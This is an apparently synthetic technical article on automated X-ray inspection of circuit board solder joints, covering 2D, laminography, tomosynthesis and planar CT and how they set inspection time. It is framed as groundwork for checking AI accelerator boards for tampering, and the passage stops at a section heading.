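# Throughput and cost of automated X-ray inspection of circuit boards, and what they imply for AI accelerator clusters

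## What X-ray inspection checks on a circuit board

In automated X-ray inspection (AXI), a machine X-rays an assembled circuit board and software judges each solder joint. Electronics factories use it mostly for joints beneath a component, which a camera cannot see. Large chips, including the accelerators that train and run AI models, have the most joints of this kind. One proposal for securing AI hardware would use the same machines to look for signs of tampering. An operator would image every accelerator board (a board that carries one or more AI chips) in a large cluster and compare each image with that of a board known to be good. Estimates of the time and money this would take have to start from ordinary manufacturing, where the machines have a track record.

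### The assembly line

A bare circuit board is a sheet of laminate, glass fibre in epoxy resin, with copper wiring on its surfaces and usually in layers inside. The copper ends in exposed pads where components will sit. A printer first presses solder paste through a stencil onto these pads. The paste is a mixture of powdered solder and a cleaning agent called flux. Machines then place the components on the wet paste, and the board passes through a reflow oven, which melts the solder. As the solder cools, each deposit hardens into a solder joint, a small piece of metal that holds the component down and carries current.

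Traditional tin-lead solder melts at about 183 °C. A common lead-free alloy, 95.5% tin with some silver and copper, melts at 217 °C and may need an oven that peaks at 260 °C, according to the trade publisher I-Connect007. Boards with components on both sides usually go through printing, placement and the oven twice. After the oven, a camera-based machine typically inspects the board first, followed by X-ray if the factory has it, and then electrical tests.

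A ball grid array (BGA) is a chip package attached to the board by a grid of solder balls on its underside. Older packages have visible metal legs along their edges. Because a BGA uses its whole underside, a package with 40 balls along each side can have 1,600 connections, compared with 160 for a package with 40 legs along each side. The balls melt in the oven, and the surface tension of the liquid solder pulls the package into line with its pads.

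The finished joints sit in a gap of a fraction of a millimetre between the package and the board. A microscope at the edge shows the outer rows, and an endoscope shows some of the inner ones. I-Connect007's *Knocking Down the Bone Pile* points out that neither can show a cavity inside a solder ball. Repair is also expensive. *Development of an In-Line X-Ray System for Automated Inspection of Defects* (Nicholson, Mitchard and colleagues, 2006), which describes a European prototype, states that one bad joint means removing and replacing the entire package.

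### Why solder shows up

An X-ray tube on one side of the board sends a beam through it to a detector on the other. Each thin slice of material removes the same fraction of whatever reaches it, so the intensity falls exponentially with thickness. For a uniform material the US National Bureau of Standards' *Photon Cross Sections, Attenuation Coefficients, and Energy Absorption Coefficients* gives a law equivalent to:

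I = I₀ × exp[−(μ/ρ) × ρ × x]

I₀ is the X-ray intensity entering the material, I is the intensity leaving it, x is the thickness in centimetres and ρ is the density in grams per cubic centimetre. The mass attenuation coefficient μ/ρ, in cm²/g, depends on the element and the X-ray energy.

Nicholson and colleagues imaged a 180-ball BGA with an X-ray tube at 95 kilovolts. A tube at that voltage emits X-rays of many energies up to 95 kiloelectronvolts (keV). The table below uses a single energy of 50 keV to represent the whole range.

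| Material | μ/ρ at 50 keV (cm²/g) | Density (g/cm³) | Passes through 0.5 mm | Passes through a typical thickness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead-free solder, treated as pure tin | 9.8 (estimate) | 7.29 | 3% | 3% (ball, 0.5 mm) |
| Copper | 2.52 | 8.93 | 32% | 92% (one layer, 0.035 mm) |
| Board laminate | 0.25 (estimate) | 1.9 (assumed) | 98% | 93% (board, 1.6 mm) |

The copper coefficient comes from the National Bureau of Standards' *X-ray Attenuation Coefficients From 10 kev to 100 Mev*. Its table for tin ends at 30 keV, where the value is 42.4, so the estimate assumes that tin's coefficient falls between 30 and 50 keV by the same factor as copper's, about 4.3. The laminate figure assumes equal weights of silica and carbon. All the thicknesses are assumptions. The estimate also treats the solder as tin, which is a small simplification because most lead-free alloys are about 97% tin, according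 to Circuits Assembly's *X-Ray Imaging of Pb-Free Solder Joints*.

Solder absorbs far more of the beam than the other materials, even if the inputs are rough. The difference is smaller in a real machine than in the table, because the higher-energy part of the beam passes through solder more easily than 50 keV X-rays do. Silicon is nearly as transparent as laminate, so the chip itself hardly darkens the image. Copper absorbs more as layers are added, and ten solid layers of the thickness in the table would pass only 45% of the beam.

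I-Connect007 reports an old rule of thumb that image intensifiers, a type of X-ray detector, clearly show differences in absorption of at least 2%. Using the table's figures, a 2% change in the transmitted beam corresponds to about 3 micrometres of solder, 9 micrometres of copper or 0.4 mm of laminate. In practice, noise and blur raise these limits.

Lead-free solder keeps most of this contrast. Thomas and Cardoso (2017), in *X-Ray Inspection of Lead and Lead-Free Solder Joints*, compared the alloys for a machine whose X-rays reached 150 keV. Solders made mostly of tin gave about 88% of the contrast of tin-lead solder, and they expected the loss to make little difference to inspection. Absorption rises roughly with the cube of an element's atomic number, according to Electronic Design's *Lead-Free Solder Drives X-Ray Inspection*, and lead has atomic number 82 against 50 for tin. But this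 approximation breaks down at the energies where X-rays become able to eject an atom's innermost electrons, because absorption jumps there. De Jonge, Tran and colleagues (2007), in *Measurement of the x-ray mass attenuation coefficient*, used thin foils to show that tin's absorption jumps about sixfold at 29.2 keV. Lead's jump comes only at 88 keV, so at 50 keV its mass attenuation coefficient is 8.49, a little below the estimate for tin. Lead still absorbs more per millimetre because it is denser.

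### The defects and how they look

An X-ray image taken from directly above shows how much absorbing material the X-rays passed through at each point on the board. A sound BGA joint appears as a round, evenly shaded disc the same size as its neighbours, dark on some displays and bright on others. When a board has parts on both sides, their shadows overlap. 3D machines address this by computing separate layers from several views.

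A bridge is solder that joins two neighbouring balls and short-circuits them. It appears as a dark neck between two discs, and I-Connect007 calls it easy to identify. Excess paste or a shifted package can cause it. Moisture can also cause it through popcorning, in which water trapped in the package turns to steam in the oven and makes the underside bulge, squeezing the molten balls into one another.

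Voids are gas bubbles in the solder that show as pale spots inside the disc. Industry acceptance standards allow them to cover up to 30% of a ball's area in the X-ray image, but aerospace, defence and medical buyers may set the limit as low as 10%, according to I-Connect007. A single round void at the 30% limit is more than half as wide as the ball.

Misalignment shows as discs that are off-centre on their pads. Insufficient solder makes a disc smaller or paler than the rest, and a missing ball leaves a blank. The standards treat variation in ball size and shape as a warning about the process rather than a defect in itself, so uneven balls are not always grounds for rejection.

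Open joints are harder to detect. I-Connect007 describes two forms. In one, the ball fails to collapse in the oven and never touches the pad. In the other, called a non-wet open, the paste and ball melt together properly but do not bond to the copper. Software can measure that an uncollapsed ball is taller and narrower than its neighbours, but it has much less to measure when a ball of normal shape has failed to bond.

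The most troublesome defect is head-in-pillow, in which a solder ball rests on the board's solder without fusing to it. In one example from I-Connect007, the gap was about 5 micrometres. Such a gap is almost invisible from straight above, because the X-rays still pass through the same amount of solder. Operators therefore look at the joint from several sides with the view tilted, and the I-Connect007 article recommends a tilt of 55 to 70 degrees.

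Whether an oblique view reveals a head-in-pillow defect depends on the shape of the joint. According to Circuits Assembly, a trade magazine, if the board's solder has set as a dome below the ball, that view shows the two as distinct shapes, but if it has set as a dish that cups the ball, even the most sensitive equipment cannot reveal the separation. This helps explain why claims about detecting the defect conflict. ViTrox, which makes AXI machines, lists the defect among those its inline model covers but gives no detection rate, while another equipment maker conceded in I-Connect007 that finding it was still a manual job across the industry.

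### From image to verdict

Nicholson and colleagues built prototype software that turns such images into decisions. Short exposures made the raw images noisy, so the program smoothed them first. It then separated balls from background with a brightness threshold recalculated for each part of the image, because a single threshold merged some balls with the background and shrank others. It measured features of each ball, such as area, height, width and the roughness of the outline, and compared them with a model derived from good joints. It marked acceptable joints green, joints that failed one condition yellow, and bad joints red. The program reliably caught badly bonded balls, but the team had produced those defects on purpose and said the next step was to test the program on many real-world images.

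An inspection program can make two kinds of error. It can flag a good joint as defective, which is called a false call, or pass a defective joint as good, which is called an escape. Stricter limits on the same measurements reduce escapes but add false calls. Factories usually state false-call and defect rates in parts per million joints (ppmJ), because the number of joints varies so much between boards. On a board with 5,000 joints, a false-call rate of 200 ppmJ means an average of one false call per board.

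### What the other tests find

AXI is one of several checks, and each misses some defects that another catches. Automated optical inspection photographs the board and compares what is visible with the design. In-circuit test presses spring-loaded pins onto test points and measures the circuit piece by piece. Functional test powers up the board and checks whether it works as it should in use.

| Method | Finds | Misses |
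|---|---|---|
| Optical inspection | Missing, reversed, shifted or wrongly marked parts; bad joints in plain view | Joints under a package; voids |
| AXI | Bridges, voids, missing balls, misalignment and many open joints, including those under a package | Dead chips and wrong values in parts that look right; some head-in-pillow joints |
| In-circuit test | Shorts, opens and wrong values wherever a pin can reach | Circuits without a test point; weak joints that still conduct |
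| Functional test | Failures that affect the board's operation during the test | Weak joints that still conduct; often the exact place of a fault |

The main reason to add X-ray inspection to electrical testing is to find weak joints that still conduct. In a head-in-pillow joint, the two pieces of solder touch, so current flows and the board passes. When the board later flexes or warms up, the contact opens and the product fails in use. Seelig's *Head-in-Pillow BGA Defects* also reports that functional testing usually misses this defect, which then shows up only in the field. However, X-ray inspection doesn't catch it dependably either, which weakens the case for adding it.

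### Inline, offline and sampling

An inline machine is part of the production line, so every board passes through it at the pace of the line. An offline machine is separate from the line, and staff bring boards to it, often to investigate a fault. Cycle time is the time a machine takes per board, including loading and unloading. Takt time is the longest a station can spend on each board without slowing the line. If the takt time is 30 seconds and the X-ray machine takes 60, the factory must buy two machines, inspect less of each board, or inspect fewer boards.

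Nicholson and colleagues wrote in 2006 that many manufacturers already owned offline X-ray systems but hesitated to put them inline because they feared a bottleneck. The team's target production line allowed less than 30 seconds to inspect a ball grid array (BGA). Lead-lined doors would have reduced throughput because the X-ray tube would have had to shut off each time a door opened and then warm up again. The team instead planned open, lead-lined tunnels up to a metre long, with a slot about 30 mm high for the boards.

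A factory that cannot inspect every board can inspect a sample. Sampling works well for faults that affect many boards at once, such as those caused by a clogged stencil or an oven at the wrong temperature, because almost any sample will contain them. It works badly for isolated faults: if 1% of boards have a defect at random, a sample of 20 has only an 18% chance of including a defective one, and any defective boards outside the sample go uninspected.

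## How 2D, 2.5D and 3D systems form an image

Inspection time depends first on how many X-ray images the machine takes of each part of the board. A 2D system takes one. Most 3D systems take between eight and a few hundred from different directions and use them to compute images of horizontal layers of the board.

Boards with components on both faces are the main reason to take the extra images. For example, a board 1.6 mm thick might carry the same BGA at the same spot on each face, with joints 0.6 mm wide, 0.4 mm tall and 1.0 mm apart. The centres of the upper joints would then sit 2 mm above the centres of the lower ones. The joint width and spacing come from a package in *Development of High Speed Oblique X-ray CT System for Printed Circuit Board* (Teramoto, Murakoshi and colleagues, 2007), and the other dimensions are assumptions.

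### Magnification, resolution and field of view

X-rays spread out from a small spot inside the tube, so the board casts an enlarged shadow on the detector. Four formulas describe the result, the last three at the scale of the board:

- Magnification: M = D / d
- Effective pixel size = p / M
- Field of view = W / M
- Focal-spot blur = f × (1 − 1/M)

D is the distance from the spot to the detector, and d is the distance from the spot to the board. The detector has width W and pixels of width p, and the spot has width f. The image blurs because each point of the spot casts its own slightly displaced shadow, which gives every edge a soft border. According to Electronic Design's *3-D X-Ray Inspection Looks Into the Void* (2009), moving the board closer to the spot increases both the magnification and the width of this border on the detector.

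In *Spatial resolution of a laboratory based X-Ray cone-beam laminography scanning system* (Deyhle, Towsyfyan and colleagues, 2020), the detector was 802 mm from the source and the specimen was 255 mm from the source, giving a magnification of 3.14. The detector was 400 mm wide with 0.2 mm pixels, so each pixel covered 63.7 µm of the specimen and the field of view was 127.4 mm wide. The table below extends this example to higher magnifications, assuming a 5 µm focal spot and a board 400 mm square.

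| Magnification | Effective pixel | Width of field | Fields to cover the board | Blur from a 5 µm spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.14 | 63.7 µm | 127.4 mm | 16 | 3.4 µm |
| 10 | 20 µm | 40 mm | 100 | 4.5 µm |
| 20 | 10 µm | 20 mm | 400 | 4.8 µm |
| 40 | 5 µm | 10 mm | 1,600 | 4.9 µm |

The detector is always 2,000 pixels across, so halving the pixel size halves the width of the field and quadruples the number of fields needed to cover the board. As magnification rises, the blur approaches the width of the spot. With a 50 µm spot, it would be 45 µm at a magnification of 10, and the 20 µm pixels would be wasted. High magnification also brings the source close to the board. At 40 times, the gap in this example is 20 mm, and a tall component could get in the way.

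### 2D

A 2D system places the source, board and detector in a vertical line and takes one image per field. Where a ray crosses several materials, the exponents in the absorption law add up:

−ln(I/I₀) = μ₁t₁ + μ₂t₂ + μ₃t₃ + …

Here μ is the absorption per unit length of each material on the ray's path, and t is that material's thickness. The order of the materials does not affect the sum, so the image contains no information about height.

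In the test case, every upper joint near the middle of the image lies directly over a lower one. By the estimate used earlier for 50 keV X-rays, 0.4 mm of solder transmits about 6% of the beam, so a pair of joints transmits only about 0.3%. A void in the upper joint brightens the image by the same amount as an equal void in the lower joint. Towards the edges, the rays slant and the two grids shift relative to each other in the image. At a magnification of 10 in the set-up above, the shift reaches half the spacing between joints at the edge of the field. This doesn't separate the joints cleanly, and it makes the overlap vary across the image.

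Silva's *2-D or 3-D X-ray* shows how this can cause false alarms in automatic inspection. In his example, a chip sits on the top face with a resistor beneath it. The resistor's solder appears to join the chip's pins, so a 2D machine would report a bridge that does not exist. Silva adds that many manufacturers avoid the problem by inspecting one face before they mount components on the other. This method does not work on a finished board.

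Another approach is to remove the known background before analysis. Machines in Nordson's *AXI X Series* do this with a patented "slice filter" that compares the board with a known good sample. Any such comparison depends on how closely the hidden face of the board matches the sample's.

### 2.5D

The term 2.5D has two meanings. SMT007 Magazine's *Introduction to Inline AXI Technology* (2014) uses it for machines that tilt the board or the detector to imitate a 3D view, and recommends them where components overlap only slightly. *Computed laminography*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IIS, uses it for layers computed from a limited range of angles, because their depth information is incomplete. The microscope maker Zeiss uses the term the same way in *XRM vs 2.5D Laminography Techniques*. Below, 2.5D means oblique views without separate layers, and 3D means any method that isolates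 layers.

An oblique view shifts the shadows of the two faces relative to each other. For a tilt α from the vertical and a height difference h, the shift is h × tan α at the scale of the board. At 45 degrees, the lower joints in the test case shift by 2 mm, or two spacings, so nearly all of them end up behind upper joints again. Tilting along a row of the grid never clears them completely, because the joints are 0.6 mm wide and the gaps between them are only 0.4 mm. Tilting along the diagonal by about 19 degrees puts each lower joint midway between four upper ones, where it just fits, but this angle is well below the 55 to 70 degrees recommended for finding head-in-pillow.

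Oblique views add information when one face of the board is clear. In an example from Dataweek, a South African trade magazine, a vertical image showed one ball about 70 µm smaller than its neighbours, and an oblique image then showed that one side of the joint had not fully fused. On a crowded double-sided board, a person or a program first has to work out which shadow belongs to which face.

### Laminography

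Laminography isolates a layer of the board during the exposure, without computation. The source and detector travel in circles on opposite sides of the board, half a turn apart. Each point in one horizontal plane always casts its shadow on the same spot of the moving detector, so that plane forms a sharp image. The shadows of points above or below the plane circle on the detector and smear into a grey background.

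The best-known early machine of this kind was the 5DX, made by Hewlett-Packard and later by its spin-off Agilent, which discontinued it in 2009. Moving a heavy X-ray tube quickly would be difficult, so the 5DX moved only the spot that emitted the X-rays. The patent *Laminography system and method with electromagnetically directed multipath radiation source* describes this type of design. Magnetic coils steer a beam of electrons around a circle on a metal target, which emits X-rays from wherever the beam lands. A fluorescent screen rotates beneath the board, and mirrors reflect its image to a camera. A stored table of coil voltages keeps the spot synchronized with the screen.

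The two circles determine which layer is sharp. If the source's circle has radius r, the detector's has radius R and the distance between them is L, the sharp plane lies at a distance z below the source:

z = L × r / (r + R)

For example, with L = 300 mm, r = 10 mm and R = 90 mm, the plane is 30 mm below the source. Stronger coil signals that widen the source's circle to about 10.75 mm lower the plane by 2 mm, enough to move from the upper joints in the test case to the lower ones without moving the board. Adding a constant voltage shifts the circle sideways, and the imaged area moves with it.

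When the upper joints are in focus in this example, each lower joint smears around a circle of about 0.6 mm radius, and neighbouring smears blur into a fairly even grey. The upper joints can then be seen separately, but with less contrast than on a single-sided board. Each further layer needs another exposure. The 5DX's sharp layer was only about 0.08 mm deep, and circuit boards are rarely flat. The machine therefore mapped the board's surface with a laser to find the right height.

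Groome, in *Adding AXI to a PCBA Test Process*, and Silva both criticise laminography for low contrast, and Groome also says it produces more false calls. Both worked for companies that sold the competing method, tomosynthesis. SMT007 Magazine also reports low contrast but describes the edges as comparatively sharp, whereas Silva considers blurred edges unavoidable.

### Tomosynthesis

Tomosynthesis takes a small set of separate images over a limited range of angles and aligns them in software, so the same set can produce an image of a layer at any height. The simplest method, shift-and-add, slides the images until the shadows of one layer coincide, then adds or averages them. Other layers don't line up, so their shadows spread out and fade.

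A simplified version of the test case has one upper joint directly above one lower joint. The upper joint absorbs 6 units and the lower one, which is short of solder, absorbs 3. The machine takes four views, tilted about 17 and 31 degrees to the left and to the right. Each position in the table is 0.6 mm wide. The software has already aligned the four views on the upper joint, so the lower joint appears one or two positions away from it.

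| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical 2D view, for comparison | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| View A, 31° left | 3 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| View B, 17° left | 0 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| View C, 17° right | 0 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| View D, 31° right | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Upper layer: average of A to D | 0.75 | 0.75 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Lower layer: average after shifting A to D | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

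For the lower layer, the software shifts view A two positions to the right, B one to the right, C one to the left and D two to the left, so the lower joint falls on position 3 in every view. The averages give the correct values of 6 and 3, along with faint ghosts of the other layer. The 2D reading of 9 would be the same if the joints swapped places or if each absorbed 4.5.

Taking the lowest absorption at each position instead of the average removes the ghosts. The upper layer becomes 0, 0, 6, 0, 0 and the lower layer 0, 0, 3, 0, 0. In a full grid, neighbouring joints overlap in many views, so this rule works only where at least one view of each point is unobstructed.

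#### Teradyne's nine simultaneous views

In March 2005, the American test-equipment maker Teradyne announced a faster version of tomosynthesis (*Teradyne Unveils Advanced 3-D X-ray Imaging Technology*, Circuits Assembly). The method comes from Thayer's patent *Off-center tomosynthesis*, which was meant to improve on an older system. That system steers its X-ray spot to eight places around a circle and takes eight images of one area, one after another. It then moves the board to the next area and starts again.

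Thayer's main design keeps the source and a large detector still. A wide beam passes through many areas of the board at once, each at a different angle, and casts their shadows on different parts of the detector. A single exposure therefore captures one view of each of eight neighbouring areas. The machine then moves the board by one area and exposes again, which captures those areas from new angles. Once an area has appeared in all eight positions, the software combines its eight views.

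The off-centre method saves more exposures on larger boards. For a square of N by N areas, the older method needs 8 × N² exposures, while the off-centre method needs at most (N + 2)², because the beam has to be centred on every area and on a border one area wide around them. For ten by ten areas, that is at most 144 exposures instead of 800.

Teradyne's commercial version divided the detector into nine regions. The ninth view is presumably the central, near-vertical one, since the patent describes eight oblique views. According to Groome, the software shifts the nine images into alignment and applies a "max-value" rule. If the pixels record brightness, this rule is the same as taking the lowest absorption in the example above.

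The board moves between images of the same area, so small errors in movement would blur the result. Thayer proposes a table accurate to within one pixel, or software that aligns the images on landmarks such as vias, the plated holes that connect a board's layers. He also says the views should be at least 25 to 30 degrees from vertical to give a useful layer.

The viewing angle controls how quickly features at other heights fade. In two opposite views at angle α, the shadows of a feature of width w stop overlapping once the chosen layer is w / (2 × tan α) away from it. For a 0.6 mm joint at 30 degrees, this distance is about 0.5 mm. The two faces in the test case separate well because they are 2 mm apart, but two parts of the same joint do not, because their heights differ by only a few hundredths of a millimetre.

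### Planar CT

Ordinary computed tomography (CT) rotates an object about an axis and takes images from all the way around it. This works poorly for large boards. A large board must sit far from the source so that its edges don't hit the X-ray tube as it turns, and this distance lowers the magnification. It also slows the scan, because X-ray intensity falls with the square of the distance (Dreier and Hållstedt, 2025). In some views, the X-rays would also have to travel lengthwise through the board.

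Planar CT keeps the board level and takes many oblique images around a full circle. The boundary with tomosynthesis is not sharp, because Thayer's eight views also surround each joint. Planar CT generally uses more views and a more demanding reconstruction. Teramoto and colleagues built a system of this kind with a fixed source and a rotating detector. It works in four steps:

1. The machine takes an image, turns the detector a little and moves the board along a circle of radius d × tan α. This keeps the same joint in the centre of every image.
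2. The software compares each image with one taken without a board and takes the logarithm, which gives the total absorption along every ray.
3. It filters the images to strengthen fine detail relative to broad shading. Without this filter, the finished volume would be blurred.
4. It spreads each filtered value back along its ray through a 3D grid of small cells, called voxels, and combines the contributions from all directions. Solder shows up where the contributions agree.

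The team tested the system on a BGA with known soldering defects. The scan used 32 views at a magnification of 10, and each voxel measured 5 by 5 by 10 µm. In a 2D image of the same package, the team could not tell which balls were defective. In the computed layer next to the board, the defective balls had unclear outlines, which indicated that the solder had not joined properly. A vertical slice and a microscope photograph of an outer joint both showed unmelted solder particles at the same place.

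These images came from one board and a person judged them, so they show that the defects were visible but don't provide a detection rate. More than 20 of the systems were in factories in 2007, although the software for automatic judgement was still under development.

#### The missing directions

Planar CT gives a full volume, but it is less accurate vertically than horizontally. Any structure is a sum of wave patterns that vary in different directions. An X-ray image captures only the patterns that vary at right angles to the beam, because everything along the beam adds up to one number. If every view is tilted by α from the vertical, the scan misses every pattern that varies in a direction within 90° − α of the vertical.

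The missing patterns make up a fraction 1 − sin α of all directions, which is 50% at a tilt of 30 degrees, 29% at 45 degrees and 13% at 60 degrees. Adding more views at the same tilt doesn't recover them. A thin horizontal gap consists almost entirely of patterns that run vertically, so most of its signal is missing. This is a large part of why head-in-pillow remains difficult even for 3D machines.

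Deyhle and colleagues measured a related effect on a plastic panel. When their scan covered 24.5 degrees, they could not identify a clear edge along the beam. Turning the panel to three positions widened the range to 73.5 degrees and improved the resolution in that direction. The two scans used the same number of images, so the improvement came from the wider range of angles.

The loss also appears in scans of computing hardware. Dreier and Hållstedt scanned a graphics processor wafer with a stack of eight memory chips, joined by solder bumps 20 µm wide. Horizontal slices clearly showed voids in the bumps. Vertical slices contained artefacts from the missing directions but still helped show alignment and some small defects.

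In planar CT, part of the machine has to follow a precise circle for every field of view. The VT-X750, an inline machine that the Japanese manufacturer Omron released in 2017, holds the board still and rotates the source and detector. Shichiro explains in *Development of super high-speed CT X-ray automatic inspection system* that the machine no longer stops for each image. The software corrects for the movement using the recorded time of each exposure, and a sensor measures how far the board bows. A later version offered resolutions from 3 to 30 µm.

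### NASA's comparison of 2D and 3D X-ray

In *3D X-ray CT for BGA/CGA Workmanship Defect Detection*, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) compared optical, 2D and 3D inspection on damaged packages that had gone through repeated heating and cooling (Ghaffarian, 2012). Despite the title, none of the packages was a BGA. Most were column grid arrays, ceramic packages that stand on small columns of solder instead of balls. The other sample was a stack of four memory-style packages that had failed after cycles between −55 and +125 °C.

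| Sample | Optical microscope | 2D X-ray, including oblique views | 3D CT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column grid, 1,752 solder columns | Tilted columns and damaged joints in the outer rows | Possible damage in outer columns; microcracks unclear and inner columns obscured | Tilted columns, but not the extent of joint damage |
| Column grid, 1,272 columns wrapped in copper | No result reported | Missing corner columns and possible voids | Less tilt than in the other package |
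| Stack of four packages | Obvious separation of leads from pads | No clear separation at any angle tried | Structure of the stack, but not the separation |

In the 2D images, the ceramic, the chip and a heat sink blocked the view of the inner columns. Oblique views helped little on another package, with 1,144 columns, because the columns blocked one another. Ghaffarian found lighter areas at the ends of some columns in the 1,752-column package, but considered them extremely difficult to identify as cracks without already knowing about the damage.

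The 3D scanner removed the overlap but lost magnification. It used ordinary CT, which rotates the sample in front of the source, so a large board has to be placed far from the source. Ghaffarian cut one board to within about half an inch of the package so that it could be placed closer. The image improved, but not enough to show the damage clearly.

This result is weaker evidence against planar CT, because planar CT can keep an intact board near the source. Teramoto and colleagues did see a crack 10 to 20 µm wide in the solder of a small resistor after 3,000 thermal cycles. They used 180 views and horizontal pixels of 2.5 µm, and their conditions were much easier than those in a ceramic package full of columns. Ghaffarian also tested few samples and did not measure how often an inspector would find each defect without already knowing about it. Together, the two studies show that separating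 layers is not enough to reveal a crack if the pixels are too coarse.

In earlier work at the laboratory, Ghaffarian and Mih (2004) evaluated four X-ray systems on BGA and column-grid assemblies, focusing on damage from thermal cycling (*Comparison of X-ray Inspection Systems for BGA/CCGA Quality Assurance and Crack Detection*).

### What current machines combine

Manufacturers now put several methods in one machine, so a factory can use the slower ones only where it needs them. Nordson offers up to four methods on its inline machines: 2D, the slice filter, oblique views of up to 30 degrees and planar CT, at about 3 seconds per field of view. ViTrox (2026) advertises 3D CT on its V810Ai QX1, with planar CT for double-sided boards and resolution as fine as 2 µm.

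ViTrox also claims that the QX1's tomography angle of up to 50 degrees improves the detection of head-in-pillow defects, but gives no figure for the improvement. The geometry supports this claim. If ViTrox measures the angle from the vertical, increasing it from 30 to 50 degrees cuts the share of missing directions from 50% to 23%.

Mixing methods on a single board is an older idea. Quality Magazine's *X-ray Inspection* describes an Omron machine that used CT where parts on the bottom face cast shadows and faster tomosynthesis elsewhere. Electronic Design reported in 2009 that Omron's data sheet advised using the fast mode only where the opposite face was empty. For a board like the test case, with BGAs back to back, following that advice requires CT across the whole area of the packages.

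## What sets the inspection time per board

An inline X-ray machine loads a board, images it one field of view at a time, computes the layers, judges the joints and sends the board on. Adding up these steps gives a simple model of the cycle time:

T = H + n × t + C

- T is the cycle time in seconds.
- H is the handling time, which covers moving the board in, clamping it, finding its alignment marks and moving it out.
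- n is the number of fields of view.
- t is the time per field, including the move to the next one.
- C is any computing that holds up the next board after the last image.

For example, a board with 6 seconds of handling, eight fields at 3 seconds each and 2 seconds of leftover computing takes 32 seconds. aPriori's *Automated Xray Inspection*, a guide to estimating manufacturing costs, breaks the cycle into much the same steps.

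### Handling

The housing has to contain the X-rays, so most machines open a gate, move the board in and close the gate before inspecting it. According to an EPP Europe article about the German manufacturer Viscom, this exchange used to take 10 to 12 seconds, and Viscom's X7056-II takes under 4. The machine holds several boards at once and moves them in overlapping steps, so each board travels only a short distance at a time.

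In the article's example, the total time for a board that needs 10 seconds of imaging and analysis falls from 20 seconds to 14, which raises output from 180 boards an hour to 257. Saving the same 6 seconds on a board that needs 60 seconds of imaging would raise output much less, from 51 boards an hour to 56.

The X Line 3D from GÖPEL electronic has three conveyor modules separated by lead bulkheads and can load one board, image a second and finish processing a third at the same time. The company's *Automatic X-Ray Inspection with X Line · 3D* gives a handling time of less than 4 seconds. The conveyor also determines the best transport settings for each product, because boards differ in size, weight and friction.

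Here, T is the time between one finished board and the next. When a machine holds several boards at once, each board spends longer than T inside, but the line's throughput depends only on T.

ViTrox offers two-lane machines and claims they improve cycle time by up to 50%. Presumably one lane can load while the machine images a board in the other. If all handling happens during imaging, the cycle shrinks from H + n × t to n × t. That halves the cycle only when handling takes as long as imaging, so the full 50% would apply to boards with few fields.

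### The number of fields

The number of fields depends on the area to inspect, and it roughly quadruples each time the pixel size halves.

The table below applies this to a 240 by 160 mm board and a detector 2,000 pixels square. The assumed times are 3.2 seconds per field and 10 seconds for everything else, close to the values derived below for an Omron machine. The last two columns are for a factory that inspects only two BGAs per board, each 40 mm square.

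| Pixel size | Width of field | Fields, whole board | Time | Fields, two BGAs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 µm | 60 mm | 12 | 48 s | 2 | 16 s |
| 15 µm | 30 mm | 48 | 164 s | 8 | 36 s |
| 7.5 µm | 15 mm | 176 | 573 s | 18 | 68 s |

The factor isn't exactly four because a machine can only image whole fields. Going from 15 to 7.5 µm multiplies the number of fields by 3.7 for the whole board, but only by 2.25 for the two BGAs, because the 30 mm fields extended well beyond the edges of the packages.

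Finer pixels can also lengthen each exposure. Avoiding blur at that resolution requires a smaller X-ray spot, which can't take as much power without damaging the metal target. GÖPEL electronic's *Inline X-ray inspection* describes a tube that sets the smallest spot possible at the chosen power. A weaker beam takes longer to deliver the same number of X-rays to each pixel, so imaging four times as many fields can take more than four times as long.

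Machines with line detectors scan the board in strips instead of square fields, but the scaling is similar. The X Line 3D typically works at 10 to 20 µm with a field 46 to 96 mm wide. Halving the pixel size halves the strip width, which doubles the number of strips. If the detector reads lines at a fixed rate, each strip also takes twice as long.

### Seconds per field

In the older stop-and-go method, a 3D machine moves to a position, waits for vibration to die down, takes an image and moves again. In EPP Europe's *What are AXI systems capable of in 2022?*, Andreas Türk, a product manager at GÖPEL electronic, gives a rule of thumb of 3 to 5 seconds for a field with eight oblique images, which works out at roughly half a second per image. He adds that in machines with flat-panel detectors, the stopping and starting takes much longer than the imaging. Türk's company sells a competing design,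 but Omron found the same bottleneck in its own machine.

Manufacturers have shortened this step in several ways:

- Continuous motion removes the stops. Nordson states that its moving-detector version of planar CT, at 3 seconds per field, is more than twice as fast as its earlier version, which implies more than 6 seconds before.
- Parallel detectors capture several angles at once. The X Line 3D records vertical and oblique views in a single pass while the detectors move.
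- More sensitive detectors need shorter exposures. Omron (2022) lists a more sensitive and responsive detector among the changes behind its latest speed increase, along with a faster computer and better motion control.

A factory can also take fewer images per field, but this lowers image quality. Dirk Nülle, who manages X-ray product development at Viscom, says 3D inspection needs at least nine views, and more when components on opposite faces of the board block one another.

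Ooi, Khaw and colleagues, in *AXI Applications with BTC and Connectors in Flextronics*, give a contract manufacturer's example of the trade-off. Their test boards had 21 defective joints on memory connectors. With 12 images, one machine found all 21 and made about 13 false calls. With eight images, it missed two defects and made one false call. If imaging time is proportional to the number of images, the eight-image setting cut it by a third. The sample is small, and later adjustments to the software changed the results.

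The other way to reduce the average is to use 3D only where 2D is not enough. Suppose a board has 12 fields, each of which takes 3 seconds to image in 3D or 0.5 seconds in 2D. Imaging every field in 3D takes 36 seconds. If only four fields need 3D because their components overlap, the total drops to 16 seconds.

### Computing

Reconstruction also takes time, and better methods take longer. On Viscom's machines, filtering the images first shows the layers of BGAs more clearly than simple shift-and-add, but needs more computation.

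Computing adds to the cycle only when it can't run alongside imaging. A board with eight fields, each needing 3 seconds of imaging and 2 seconds of computing, takes 40 seconds if the machine finishes computing each field before imaging the next. If the computer works on each field while the machine images the next, the board takes 26 seconds: 24 for imaging and 2 for computing the last field. If the next board can start during those final 2 seconds, the interval between boards falls to 24 seconds.

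This works only if the computer can process images as fast as the scanner captures them. If each field took 4 seconds to compute, a board with eight fields would take 32 seconds, and a faster scan would not shorten that. Omron's VT-X750 uses a graphics processor for this reason.

### How Omron halved the time

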